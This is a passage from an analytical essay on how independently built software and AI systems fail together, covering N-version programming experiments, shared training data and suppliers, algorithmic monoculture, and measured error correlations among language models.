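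Using different methods does not guarantee a more reliable combination, though. Littlewood and colleagues warn that pairing a system with a very different but much less reliable one can be worse than using two systems built by the better method. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for three systems that vote. In some constructed cases, three systems built by different but equally reliable methods do worse in a vote than three built by one method.

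### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program, working separately from the same specification. The specification was for a system that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million simulated inputs.

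The programs were good. Knight and Leveson recall in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that six of them never failed, the average program failed on 0.07 per cent of inputs, and the worst failed on 0.9 per cent. But they did not fail independently. If they had, the expected number of inputs on which at least two programs failed would have been 127, according to *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) on the software blog The Shape of Code, but the actual number was 1,255.

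Combining the programs still helped. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) reports that the average single program failed on 698 inputs in a million, while the average across all possible voting trios was about 37, a 19-fold improvement. Part of this came from outvoting one bad program, and without the worst of the 27 the improvement was 11-fold. Some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average does not guarantee how well a particular trio will perform.

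Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the technique, and several former students sharply criticized the experiment. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because a voting system's reliability depends on whether programs fail on the same input. Many of the faults that caused coincident failures in their experiment looked unrelated and were sometimes in entirely different parts of the programs.

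This reply fits the difficulty model, which does not assume that programs contain the same error. Two people can misjudge the same difficult case in different ways. Knight and Leveson could also cite a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs. Its developers followed a method closely related to the one the critics preferred, and its results also ruled out independence.

Better testing may not solve the problem either. Knight and Leveson cite a comparison of eight programs in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind correlated failures. They suggest that people who design tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Similarly, checking an AI model on held-out cases from its training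 years does not test it on conditions absent from those years.

The NASA researchers also created something close to a shock by simulating sensor failures, and ran the 20 programs in six states of their environment. Littlewood and colleagues report that the average failure probability of a single program ranged from 0.00004 in the mildest state to 0.029 in the worst, while that of a voting trio ranged from 0.00002 to 0.0024. Trios in the worst state failed more often than single programs did in four of the other five states.

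Voting still helped most in the two worst states of the NASA experiment, where it cut failures by factors of 12 and 64, compared with two to five in the other four. Most of the extra failures must therefore have affected only a minority of the programs at a time. In the example of easy and hard inputs, by contrast, voting barely helped during the shock because half of all systems failed on each hard input. The NASA results show that a shock can make every system worse without making most of them fail on the same inputs. However, the experiment had a different purpose, and six states of one simulated environment are too few to show which pattern is more common.

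### AI agents take the same test

The 1986 experiment needed 27 programs, which were expensive to write before AI agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment using these agents. The researchers gave the original specification to five coding tools, which ran 23 different models between them, and asked each model to write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 initial tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

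Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, but about 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates how closely the failures were linked, because one very unreliable program accounts for most of the expected 115. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and 121 of those pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

Most of the errors came from one geometric mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct test uses the smallest circle that contains all three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle. Those programs could therefore report that the points did not fit when they did.

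The mistake appeared across different tools and in all three languages. Within each language, at least two programs failed together on 419 inputs. The total across all languages was only 429, so nearly all of the inputs must have been the same in each language. Ron and colleagues note that faults in the 1986 programs also clustered in geometric calculations. The same part of the task seems to have been hard for both students and language models.

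The specification may have contributed. It was ambiguous about how to measure an angle in two other conditions, and some programs implemented the measurement differently from the reference program used to judge answers. The Shape of Code says that people often blame the common specification for shared mistakes, but reports no known published study that has tested this. The agents' models probably also had overlapping training data, and the experiment cannot separate that influence from the difficulty of the task.

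Voting helped the AI programs less than the students' programs. The average AI program failed on 387 inputs and the average trio on 131. But the very bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average single program would have failed on about 173 inputs and the average trio on between 112 and 140, based on the reported totals. Most of the apparent benefit therefore came from outvoting that one program. If two members of a trio make the circle mistake, they outvote the third even when it is right.

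About 68 per cent of trios never failed, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. The worst trio failed on 419 inputs, far fewer than the worst program did. A trio would therefore give real protection to a buyer who can't tell good programs from bad ones. But the experiment covers only one task, with one program for each combination of tool, model and language.

### A wider set of problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave twelve language models 224 programming contest problems, using five programming languages and three styles of prompt. They discarded programs that failed three basic tests, then compared the failures of the rest.

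They measured reliability as how often a program, or a vote among several, passed every test for a problem. It was 0.88 for single programs, 0.90 for votes among three and 0.91 for votes among five. Voting among three achieved 0.43 of the gain they calculated for programs that fail independently, and voting among five achieved 0.44.

The choice of model mattered most. Trios from a single model achieved 0.27 of the possible gain, compared with 0.44 for trios from at least two models. Mixing programming languages raised the figure from 0.37 to 0.44, and mixing prompts raised it only from 0.41 to 0.44. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the model changes the difficulty function somewhat, while changing the prompt hardly affects it.

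No combination of models beat the best single model. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS, one of its two members, reached 0.98 alone. The twelve models did not include the largest available. Stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but repeated attempts by the same strong model still tended to fail on the same tests.

Counting coincident failures can also miss shared weaknesses. Nogueira and colleagues read roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They relied on overall quantities such as the grid's size, although the task depended on how values were arranged on the grid. New inputs could make such programs fail together even if they had failed on different tests before.

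The comparison with independence assumes that all tests are equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee showed is unrealistic. Some of the lost gain therefore comes from uneven difficulty and would appear even if the models had nothing else in common, although the loss to anyone relying on the vote is the same whatever its cause.

Nogueira and colleagues tried to allow for this by separating ordinary tests from edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. Their score for overlapping failures, which is zero under independence, was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. They conclude that failures become more aligned under harder conditions. That may be true, but the score also grows with roughly the square root of the number of tests, and each problem had about 21 edge cases and ten ordinary tests. The score would have risen to about 3.0 even with no change in correlation, so the larger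 number of tests may explain most of the increase.

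## What today's AI systems share: data, methods and suppliers

The coding agents in the previous section may have made the same geometric mistake because their models had learned from the same text. AI systems from separate companies can share the past cases they learn from, the text and base models they are built from, their builders' methods and tests, the data they read each day, and the computers they run on. Some of these links can make every system wrong in a crisis, while others can only shut every system down.

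### One history

Lenders in the same country learn from borrowers who lived through the same economy. Even if two lenders buy data from different companies and have no customers in common, neither will have records of a pandemic if none occurred in the years their data covers. Buying data from more companies wouldn't change this. Because all these lenders share the same history, it is the most concentrated layer, though market-share figures don't measure it.

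Adding a crisis to the data only partly solves the problem. In the car loan data that Fritsch and Prescott studied, the link between unemployment and default was much weaker after 2020, probably in part because of government payments and lenient lenders. If many lenders refit their models to those years, the models could all understate defaults in a recession without such help, after overstating them in 2020.

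Experiments support the idea that shared data makes systems fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) defines a systemic failure as one in which every company's model fails the same person, and compares how often this happens with the rate expected from the companies' separate failure rates. When companies shared training data, their outcomes became more alike. Results were mixed when companies shared a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. The effect depended on how developers adapted it, according to elmerdata's blog post *Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026). These experiments did not study crises, and Bommasani and colleagues note that researchers still need to consider distribution shift.

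### Text, base models and distillation

Language models learn from huge collections of web pages, books and computer code, and different companies' collections overlap. Each collection stops at some date before the model's release. If a new virus appears after that date, it will be missing from the training data of that model and of every rival trained at about the same time. Developers can let models search the web for recent facts, but rival models may then rely on the same few news pages.

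A shared base model can link systems that do entirely different jobs. Banks and asset managers use AI for credit scoring, fraud detection and portfolio management. Weistroffer's European Central Bank (ECB) paper, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), finds that the same technology could expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). In a lockdown, for example, a fraud detector and a credit scorer built on one base model might both give wrong results for customers whose spending suddenly changes. The number of firms exposed to such links is growing. About one in five EU companies used some form of AI in 2025, up from roughly 13.5 per cent in 2024, according to Eurostat figures cited by EconoTimes.

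Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, creates a less visible link. The weaker model can reproduce the stronger one's mistakes even if their builders are competitors that have never been in contact. This breaks the assumption in Eckhardt and Lee's theory that each builder is a separate draw from the population. Market-share figures understate how much sharing there is because they count the two models separately. A customer who buys from two suppliers could therefore get two versions of much the same model.

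Commercial models from different suppliers tend to fail the same people. Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of nine systems that processed text, images or speech, from companies including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. On all 11 data sets, the systems all failed or all succeeded more often than the baseline predicted. When one supplier's system became more accurate, this mostly helped people whom the other systems already classified correctly. In a separate test on 656 images of skin lesions, three models gave more uniform results than the baseline for darker skin but not for lighter skin, while two dermatologists showed no such difference.

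A shortage of training images of darker skin would explain that pattern, but the companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers could not check. Some of the agreement could also arise because certain photographs, such as blurred ones, are hard for any system. These older results mainly show that buying from several suppliers does not guarantee different mistakes.

### Methods, tests and job applicants

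Builders with different data may still choose similar designs and compare their models on the same public tests, called benchmarks. If a benchmark contains mostly ordinary cases, builders who use it will tend to favour the same kind of model. The steady system in the previous section's example, which failed on 5 per cent of all inputs, made a good backup. On a benchmark of ordinary cases, however, it would score worse than a system that fails on 1.5 per cent, so every builder who chose models by their benchmark scores would reject it.

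The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI traders might take increasingly correlated positions. According to elmerdata, the committee named as possible reasons a small number of widely used models, common data sets, and a general convergence on similar designs. Developers can converge on similar designs even if they share no supplier.

The best evidence on partly shared systems in use comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, FAccT, June 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. For each employer, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random people in the pymetrics database. The models therefore differed, but they used the same method and mostly the same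 games. An applicant's results also carried over to any other application within 330 days.

On average, the models recommended against 41.8 per cent of applications, which usually meant rejection without human review. If four models rejected applicants independently at that rate, all four would reject about 3 per cent of people. Among people who applied to four positions, the actual share was 10 per cent. Among those who applied to ten, 4 per cent were rejected for all ten. In 42 cases employers shared the same model, but few applicants were assessed by the same model at two employers, so most of the overlap must have come from different but similar models.

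The researchers had 495 of the models score 939 applicants, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. When the researchers simulated people applying more widely to related jobs, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected by every employer below 0.1 per cent, whereas ten would have been enough if the rejections were independent.

It is harder to tell how much of this comes from having one vendor, because even wholly separate recruiters would tend to reject applicants who are weak candidates for most jobs. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues use an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, independence predicted the rate of universal rejection very well. But its designers deliberately made the applications about equally appealing, so few were weak enough for every company to reject. The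 comparison therefore probably exaggerates the vendor's effect. The vendor data also record everyday rejections, so they don't show what would happen if a shock made the games a poor guide to job performance.

### Live data

Even models that share nothing else can fail together if they read the same live data. In a crisis, a statistics office might publish late, a price feed might freeze or a sensor network might lose power. He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, study this problem in groups of AI agents that vote on whether to approve an action, such as shutting down a copy of a database. They ask how few faults could affect enough agents for the group to approve a bad action.

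Suppose there are five reviewers, and three must approve. Two read feed A, two read feed B and one reads feed C. A single faulty feed reaches at most two reviewers, so it takes two faults to reach three. If a sixth reviewer also reads feed A and the group still requires only three approvals, a fault in feed A alone reaches three reviewers, which makes the group easier to mislead. He and Yu prove that adding reviewers without raising the number of required approvals can never increase the number of faults needed to mislead the group.

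Under their measure, three different models that read one corrupted feed have a single point of failure. One model run three times on separate sources can do better, if the model is sound. The result also depends on how far back someone traces the data, because two feeds that look separate may both come from one database.

A fault that reaches a reviewer doesn't necessarily mislead it, so the measure gives a worst case. He and Yu rely on proofs and simulations, which don't measure how many real systems share a feed. The best figures for this layer come from British finance. In 2024, the three largest data suppliers accounted for 33 per cent of all the data suppliers that firms reported, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS of a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

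### Clouds and chips

The same two regulators published a new survey in October 2026, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded to it and that outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of their AI systems, up from 33 per cent in 2024. Among systems that firms rated highly material, the share rose from 35 to 53 per cent. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79 per cent of the reported relationships.

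The table compares this with the 2024 figures. The last column gives the minimum chance that two randomly chosen relationships involve the same supplier. If the top three suppliers together hold a share s, this minimum is s²/3, which assumes the three are equally large.

| What firms buy | Share of the three largest suppliers | Chance that two relationships share a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and computing, 2026 | 79% | at least 21% |
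| Cloud, 2024 | 73% | at least 18% |
| Models, 2024 | 44% | at least 6% |
| Data, 2024 | 33% | at least 4% |

Concentration is highest in cloud services, lower in models and lowest in data. But these figures count relationships, so a contract for a bank's main payment system counts the same as one for a minor tool. The regulators warn against direct comparisons between surveys, because the respondents and the questions differed. Ten large firms accounted for 43 per cent of all the systems reported, according to Wraight (2026) in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*.

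Highly material systems made up only 7 per cent of the total in 2026, down from 16 per cent, but their number rose. If the samples are comparable, the number of such systems from outside suppliers must have grown by more than half. Only 24 per cent of respondents reported deep knowledge of outside suppliers' AI, compared with 77 per cent for systems they had developed themselves, and 81 per cent relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. Many of them would therefore struggle to find out whether two suppliers' models derive from the same earlier model.

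Central banks have begun to treat reliance on shared providers as a risk to the whole financial system. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns in its foreword that heavy reliance on a few outside providers increases operational risk for companies and public authorities. In the Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Financial Policy Committee says that advances in AI are deepening connections between firms through common technologies and providers.

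Rival AI systems can become unavailable at the same time if they share a supplier. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, made both ChatGPT and Claude unreachable for many users. In its incident report, Cloudflare traced the fault to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. The file then exceeded the limit set in Cloudflare's traffic-routing software, causing that software to fail. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours later. Anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost access to both.

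A disruption to chip supply would affect AI systems more slowly. Nvidia, AMD and Google all depend on TSMC to manufacture their most advanced AI chips, most of which it makes in Taiwan. A war there would not stop chips already running in data centres elsewhere, but it could leave companies short of computing power just when many of them needed to retrain their models for changed conditions.

### A second supplier with the same past

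The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB, 2025) distinguishes between concentrated suppliers, which create single points of failure, and uniform models, which create correlated exposures. Customers can reduce the first problem by changing suppliers, but this may do nothing about the second if all the suppliers trained their models on historical data that doesn't include a crisis like the one that occurs.

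Suppose a firm runs two AI systems from one supplier, and an outage there stops both in 1 per cent of weeks. Each week there is also a 0.1 per cent chance of a shock that neither system's training data covers, which makes both fail 60 per cent of the time. The firm loses both systems in about 1.06 per cent of weeks. If it moves one system to a second supplier whose outages are equally frequent but independent, the figure falls to about 0.07 per cent.

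That is a reduction of more than 90 per cent, and the firm would be right to make the change. But most of the remaining risk comes from the shock, and adding a third system from another supplier would lower the total only to about 0.06 per cent if the shock made that one fail too. In ten years without such a shock, the firm would see about five outages if it used one supplier, and probably none that hit both systems if it used two, so it might wrongly conclude that it had solved the problem.

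The two kinds of failure also differ in how easily they are noticed and repaired. Everyone notices when a service stops responding, and one repair can restore it for all customers. A model that has learned an outdated relation keeps producing answers, and each builder has to find and correct the fault separately.

Britain's rules for critical third parties mainly address outages. The Treasury has designated Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, and regulators were due to start overseeing them in July 2026. Wraight explains that this oversight concerns resilience and that banks remain responsible for managing their own risks. A cloud service could meet every standard for staying online even if the credit models it runs for ten banks all fail in the next recession.

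### Worse decisions without a shock

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, a 2021 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, proves that sharing a model can do harm even when nothing unusual happens and the model is better than what it replaces. In the paper's setup, as elmerdata describes it, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can use either its own recruiter or a more accurate shared algorithm.

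In an invented example, one suitable person and two equally unsuitable people apply, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's recruiter ranks the suitable person first 60 per cent of the time, second 25 per cent and last 15 per cent. The algorithm does slightly better, at 65, 22 and 13 per cent.

If both firms use their own recruiters, the first firm hires the suitable person 60 per cent of the time. When it hires an unsuitable person instead, the second firm's recruiter independently picks the right one of the remaining two 72.5 per cent of the time. One of the firms therefore hires the suitable person in 89 per cent of cases. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take whoever came second in the same ranking, so the suitable person is hired only if the algorithm put them in the top two, which happens 87 per cent of the time.

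Yet each firm has a reason to adopt the algorithm. When each firm uses its own recruiter, each has a 44.5 per cent chance of getting the suitable person. A firm that switches alone raises its chance to 47.7 per cent and lowers its competitor's to 42.7 per cent. The competitor can then raise its chance to 43.5 per cent by switching too, which leaves both firms worse off than when they started. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

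The effect doesn't always occur. Kleinberg and Raghavan identify kinds of ranking errors for which a shared algorithm does no harm. Robert Kleinberg, Erald Sinanaj and Éva Tardos later found a limit on the loss. Under their assumptions, the best possible outcome is at most twice as good as the one firms reach when each pursues its own interest.

Raghavan has since questioned other objections to monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), he and Brian Hedden point out that an applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by another. Once the first firm has hired its top choice, the next firm chooses from a smaller pool, and someone lower in the ranking gets a job. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one however the firms choose. This argument works less well outside hiring. A hospital has no fixed number of sepsis cases to diagnose,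 so if every hospital's model misses the same kind of patient, no other patient benefits.

Hedden and Raghavan take one objection more seriously, though they do not find it decisive. A shared model may keep selecting the kinds of people it already rates highly, so its users never find out whether it was wrong about the others. If every lender turns away the same applicants, no lender will have records of whether they would have repaid. A shared model can therefore narrow the data available to train the next generation of models. They reply that its users could deliberately try some uncertain candidates.

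A shock can make a small loss from sharing an algorithm much larger. Suppose the shock reverses the algorithm's ranking in the hiring example, so that the suitable person comes last 65 per cent of the time, while the recruiters remain as accurate as before.

| Who ranks the applicants | Suitable person hired, normal times | Suitable person hired, shock |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own recruiter | 89% | 89% |
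| A recruiter at one firm, the algorithm at the other | 90% | 73% |
| The shared algorithm at both | 87% | 35% |

In normal times, the mixed arrangement is the best of the three, and sharing the algorithm is only two percentage points worse than using two recruiters. During the shock, it is 54 points worse. The same shock might also mislead recruiters, and then keeping one would help less.

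## How often current models are wrong together

Researchers measure the combined effect of shared data, methods and suppliers by giving many models the same questions and counting the mistakes they have in common. On one public leaderboard, two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Yet each of 330 mathematics problems was solved by at least one of 67 models. These figures can both be right because the first measures how often pairs of models agree when both are wrong, while the second measures whether all the models fail on the same problem.

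### What the figures measure

Suppose two models answer the same 100 four-option questions, and each gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they pick the same wrong option. Several figures could describe this overlap.

| Measure | What it counts | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Joint error rate | Questions both get wrong, out of all questions | 10% |
| Joint failure given an error | Questions both get wrong, out of those that at least one gets wrong | 33% |
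| Agreement when both err | Identical wrong answers, out of the questions both get wrong | 60% |
| Error correlation | How strongly the errors go together, from -1 to 1 | 0.375 |
| Chance-adjusted agreement | Identical answers beyond what the models' accuracy predicts, with 1 for complete agreement | 0.31 |

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that links the joint error rate to the two models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, and their error correlation, ρ:

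P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the example, both models would be wrong on 4 per cent of questions if their errors were independent. The correlation adds 0.375 × 0.16, or 6 percentage points, for a total of 10 per cent. This total cannot exceed the error rate of the more accurate model.

The two models give the same answer on 76 questions (70 right and six wrong). Models as accurate as these but with unrelated errors would agree on about 65. The two models agree on 11 more than that, out of a largest possible excess of 35, so their chance-adjusted agreement is 31 per cent.

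*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) distinguishes models failing on the same question, which uneven difficulty alone can cause, from models giving the same wrong answer. The rate at which two models agree when both are wrong matters to anyone comparing their outputs, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong together. If two models both erred on only five questions and gave the same wrong answer to three, the rate would still be 60 per cent.

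The all-wrong rate is the share of questions that every system in a group gets wrong. For two systems, it is the joint error rate. For three or more, it can't be calculated from figures for pairs and has to be counted directly.

### Three systems, no correlation

Suppose two systems each get half of all questions wrong, independently of each other. A third system also gets half wrong, but its errors could relate to those of the first two in different ways.

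| When the third system is wrong | All three wrong | At least two wrong |
|---|---|---|
| When exactly one of the others is wrong | 0 | 3/4 |
| Half the time, whatever the others do | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| When the others are both wrong or both right | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In every row, any two of the systems are both wrong on a quarter of the questions, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. Yet the share of questions that all the systems get wrong ranges from zero to twice what full independence would give. Which group is best depends on how it is used. At least one system in the first group is always right, but a majority vote among its members is wrong three-quarters of the time.

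### Multiple-choice questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often more than 350 models give the same wrong answers. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When two models both erred, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, agreement when both erred averaged 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

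Agreeing more often than random choice would predict is only weak evidence that models are linked, because exam writers often include a wrong option that looks right, and even unrelated test-takers tend to choose it. But Kim and colleagues also found that agreement varied between pairs of models, which tempting options alone can't easily explain. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about seven percentage points higher for two models from the same company, and about eight points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models agreed more in their errors even after allowing for these links.

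On about 22 per cent of the test questions, a model from Google and one from the company Writer were both wrong, and in 99.9 per cent of those cases they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. Such a close match is hard to explain without a common origin, and a customer who bought both models as a safeguard would have gained almost no protection.

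Shared errors also distort evaluation. When Kim and colleagues graded models against another model's answers, the results overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grader had made the same mistake. In their simulated job market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 per cent of applicants received no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3 per cent if the firms' rankings had been random and unrelated. As with the pymetrics models, weak candidates account for part of that gap.

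Models can often agree on a wrong answer yet rarely all be wrong at once. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, but all 15 models were wrong on only 1.6 per cent of questions. A majority vote was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

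### Forecasts and rough estimates

Many of the AI systems that a crisis could disrupt produce numerical estimates, such as a default rate or next month's freight traffic, so it matters whether their errors cancel out.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probabilities of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Some of the outcomes had probably appeared in the models' training data, but the correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed the 154 questions that looked most likely to have this problem. All three models also overestimated the chance of an event, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

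For comparison, Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. Spiro's measure of error also makes a high correlation likely. The error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If two forecasters both correctly give a fair coin a 50 per cent chance of landing heads, they are both off by 0.5 in the same direction on every toss, so their errors are perfectly correlated even though neither has a flaw. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects how unpredictable the events were. The models did have real weaknesses, though, since the Metaculus community's forecasts had about half their average squared error. All three models are also now old.

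Unpredictable events matter less in Fermi estimation, which means making a rough estimate of something that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models to 529 such questions. They measured errors in powers of ten and averaged each model's error on each question. The mean correlation of these averages across pairs of models was 0.83. A few questions with extremely large or small answers inflated this figure, and measures less sensitive to them gave 0.64 to 0.67.

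All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, so their answers were skewed towards about a million. After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this bias, the correlation between the models' errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69, so the bias explains only part of the overlap. They also checked whether mistakes in the reference answers could explain the shared error. About 5.5 per cent of those answers looked doubtful, too few to explain most of it.

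### How many models is a group worth?

The variance formula for the 100 lenders in the first section also shows how much a group gains from averaging. If n models have equally large errors with correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is that of a single model multiplied by (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Fully independent models would achieve the same variance with a group of size

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

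For three models with a correlation of 0.77, the effective number of independent models is 3/2.54, or about 1.2, so asking all three is worth only slightly more than asking one. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. At 0.77, no number of models would be worth more than 1.3 independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the source of the earlier finding about language-model judges, uses the same formula. The nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.391, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

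| Source of the correlation | Correlation | Worth of three | Worth of ten | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters, middle of the range cited by Spiro | 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Language-model judges, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Fermi estimates by robust measures, Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.65 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Model forecasts, Spiro | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

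The effective number covers only errors that vary from question to question. If all the models are biased in the same direction, as Spiro's three were, averaging does not reduce that bias. The effective number also does not determine how often all the models are wrong together. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the test, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

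In the Fermi study, averaging thirty answers from the same model was typically only 1.7 per cent more accurate than using a single answer. If the errors had been free to cancel, the improvement would have been at least 74 per cent. Combining five different models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6 per cent compared with groups made up of just one of them, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

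Fortuna and Bertalanič also had copies of each model read one another's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread of answers within a group had shrunk by 93 per cent, but the error its members shared had not changed. The closer agreement was therefore no reason to be more confident in the answers.

### When every model is wrong

Most ways of combining models end by choosing one of their answers. A vote does this, and so does a router, which sends each question to the model that seems best suited to it. If every model is wrong, none of these methods can succeed. Chen states this as a theorem: if β is the all-wrong rate, no rule that chooses among the models' answers can be right more often than

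1 − β

(This β is unrelated to the beta factor.) In the Colombian test the limit was 98.4 per cent, and the vote fell well short of it. The right answer was nearly always available, but the vote often did not select it.

Chen's June 2026 measurements of β were wrong. They included the 17 mathematics problems, cited earlier as a counterpart to lethal shocks, that all 67 models had seemed to miss. *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026), the project's summary page, gives corrected results as of September. An audit traced 16 of the 17 to faulty grading and one to a cut-off answer. In some cases the answer key contained text such as "x=5", which no response could match. The corrected all-wrong rate is zero out of 330, and the same grading faults produced the apparent excess over what pairwise correlations predict.

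The results of the project's other tests changed too. The first version reported that every model failed the same 10 of 79 graduate-level science questions when the multiple-choice options were removed, but most of those 10 made no sense without their options. Each of the 54 questions that passed a check for this problem was answered correctly by at least one model, although four would have counted as failures for every model if a right answer had needed approval from all five AI judges. Each competition-programming problem was also solved by at least one model once the graders accepted all valid outputs. The only question in these tests that every model still failed was one of 124 from a general-knowledge benchmark, and reviewers found it ambiguous.

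The theorem still holds after the correction, as does the result that pairwise correlations can't determine β. But the correction removes the best evidence that the strongest current models share a set of questions that none can answer. Other counts of items that every model got wrong, including the 51 items for the nine judges, could have the same problem, because a wrong answer key makes every model fail at once.

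The 67 models were never all wrong on the same problem in a set of 330, but this is limited reassurance for someone with only two or three systems. Adding a model can lower but never raise the share of problems that every model gets wrong. The best model got 98.8 per cent of the problems right, missing about four, so that share could not have exceeded 1.2 per cent however similar the models were. A hospital with two sepsis models has far fewer chances that one of them will be right.

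### Does a different maker help?

Buying models from different makers makes their errors less correlated, but the benefit can be small. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on true and false claims, and counted how often two models accepted the same false one. For this comparison they used probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the error correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another kind of probe, the correlation was also lower across families, but the share was slightly higher.

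This follows from the formula at the start of the section. In the example of two models that are each wrong 20 per cent of the time, lowering the correlation by 0.1 reduces the joint error rate from 10 to 8.4 per cent. Cutting each model's error rate to 15 per cent at the original correlation reduces it to 7 per cent. Gorbett and colleagues measured joint error rates from 0.5 to 29 per cent for individual pairs, so a buyer learns much more by testing a particular pair than by checking who made the models.

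Such a test normally needs an answer key, which is hard to get in a crisis. Gorbett and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need one. They ask both models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. After correction for the models' tendency to answer yes, the check caught between 30 and 78 per cent of the shared errors in written answers. It misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models that predict defaults from an outdated link with unemployment would err in this way, so the check would be least useful for the kind of error a shock is likely to cause.

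### Taking difficulty out

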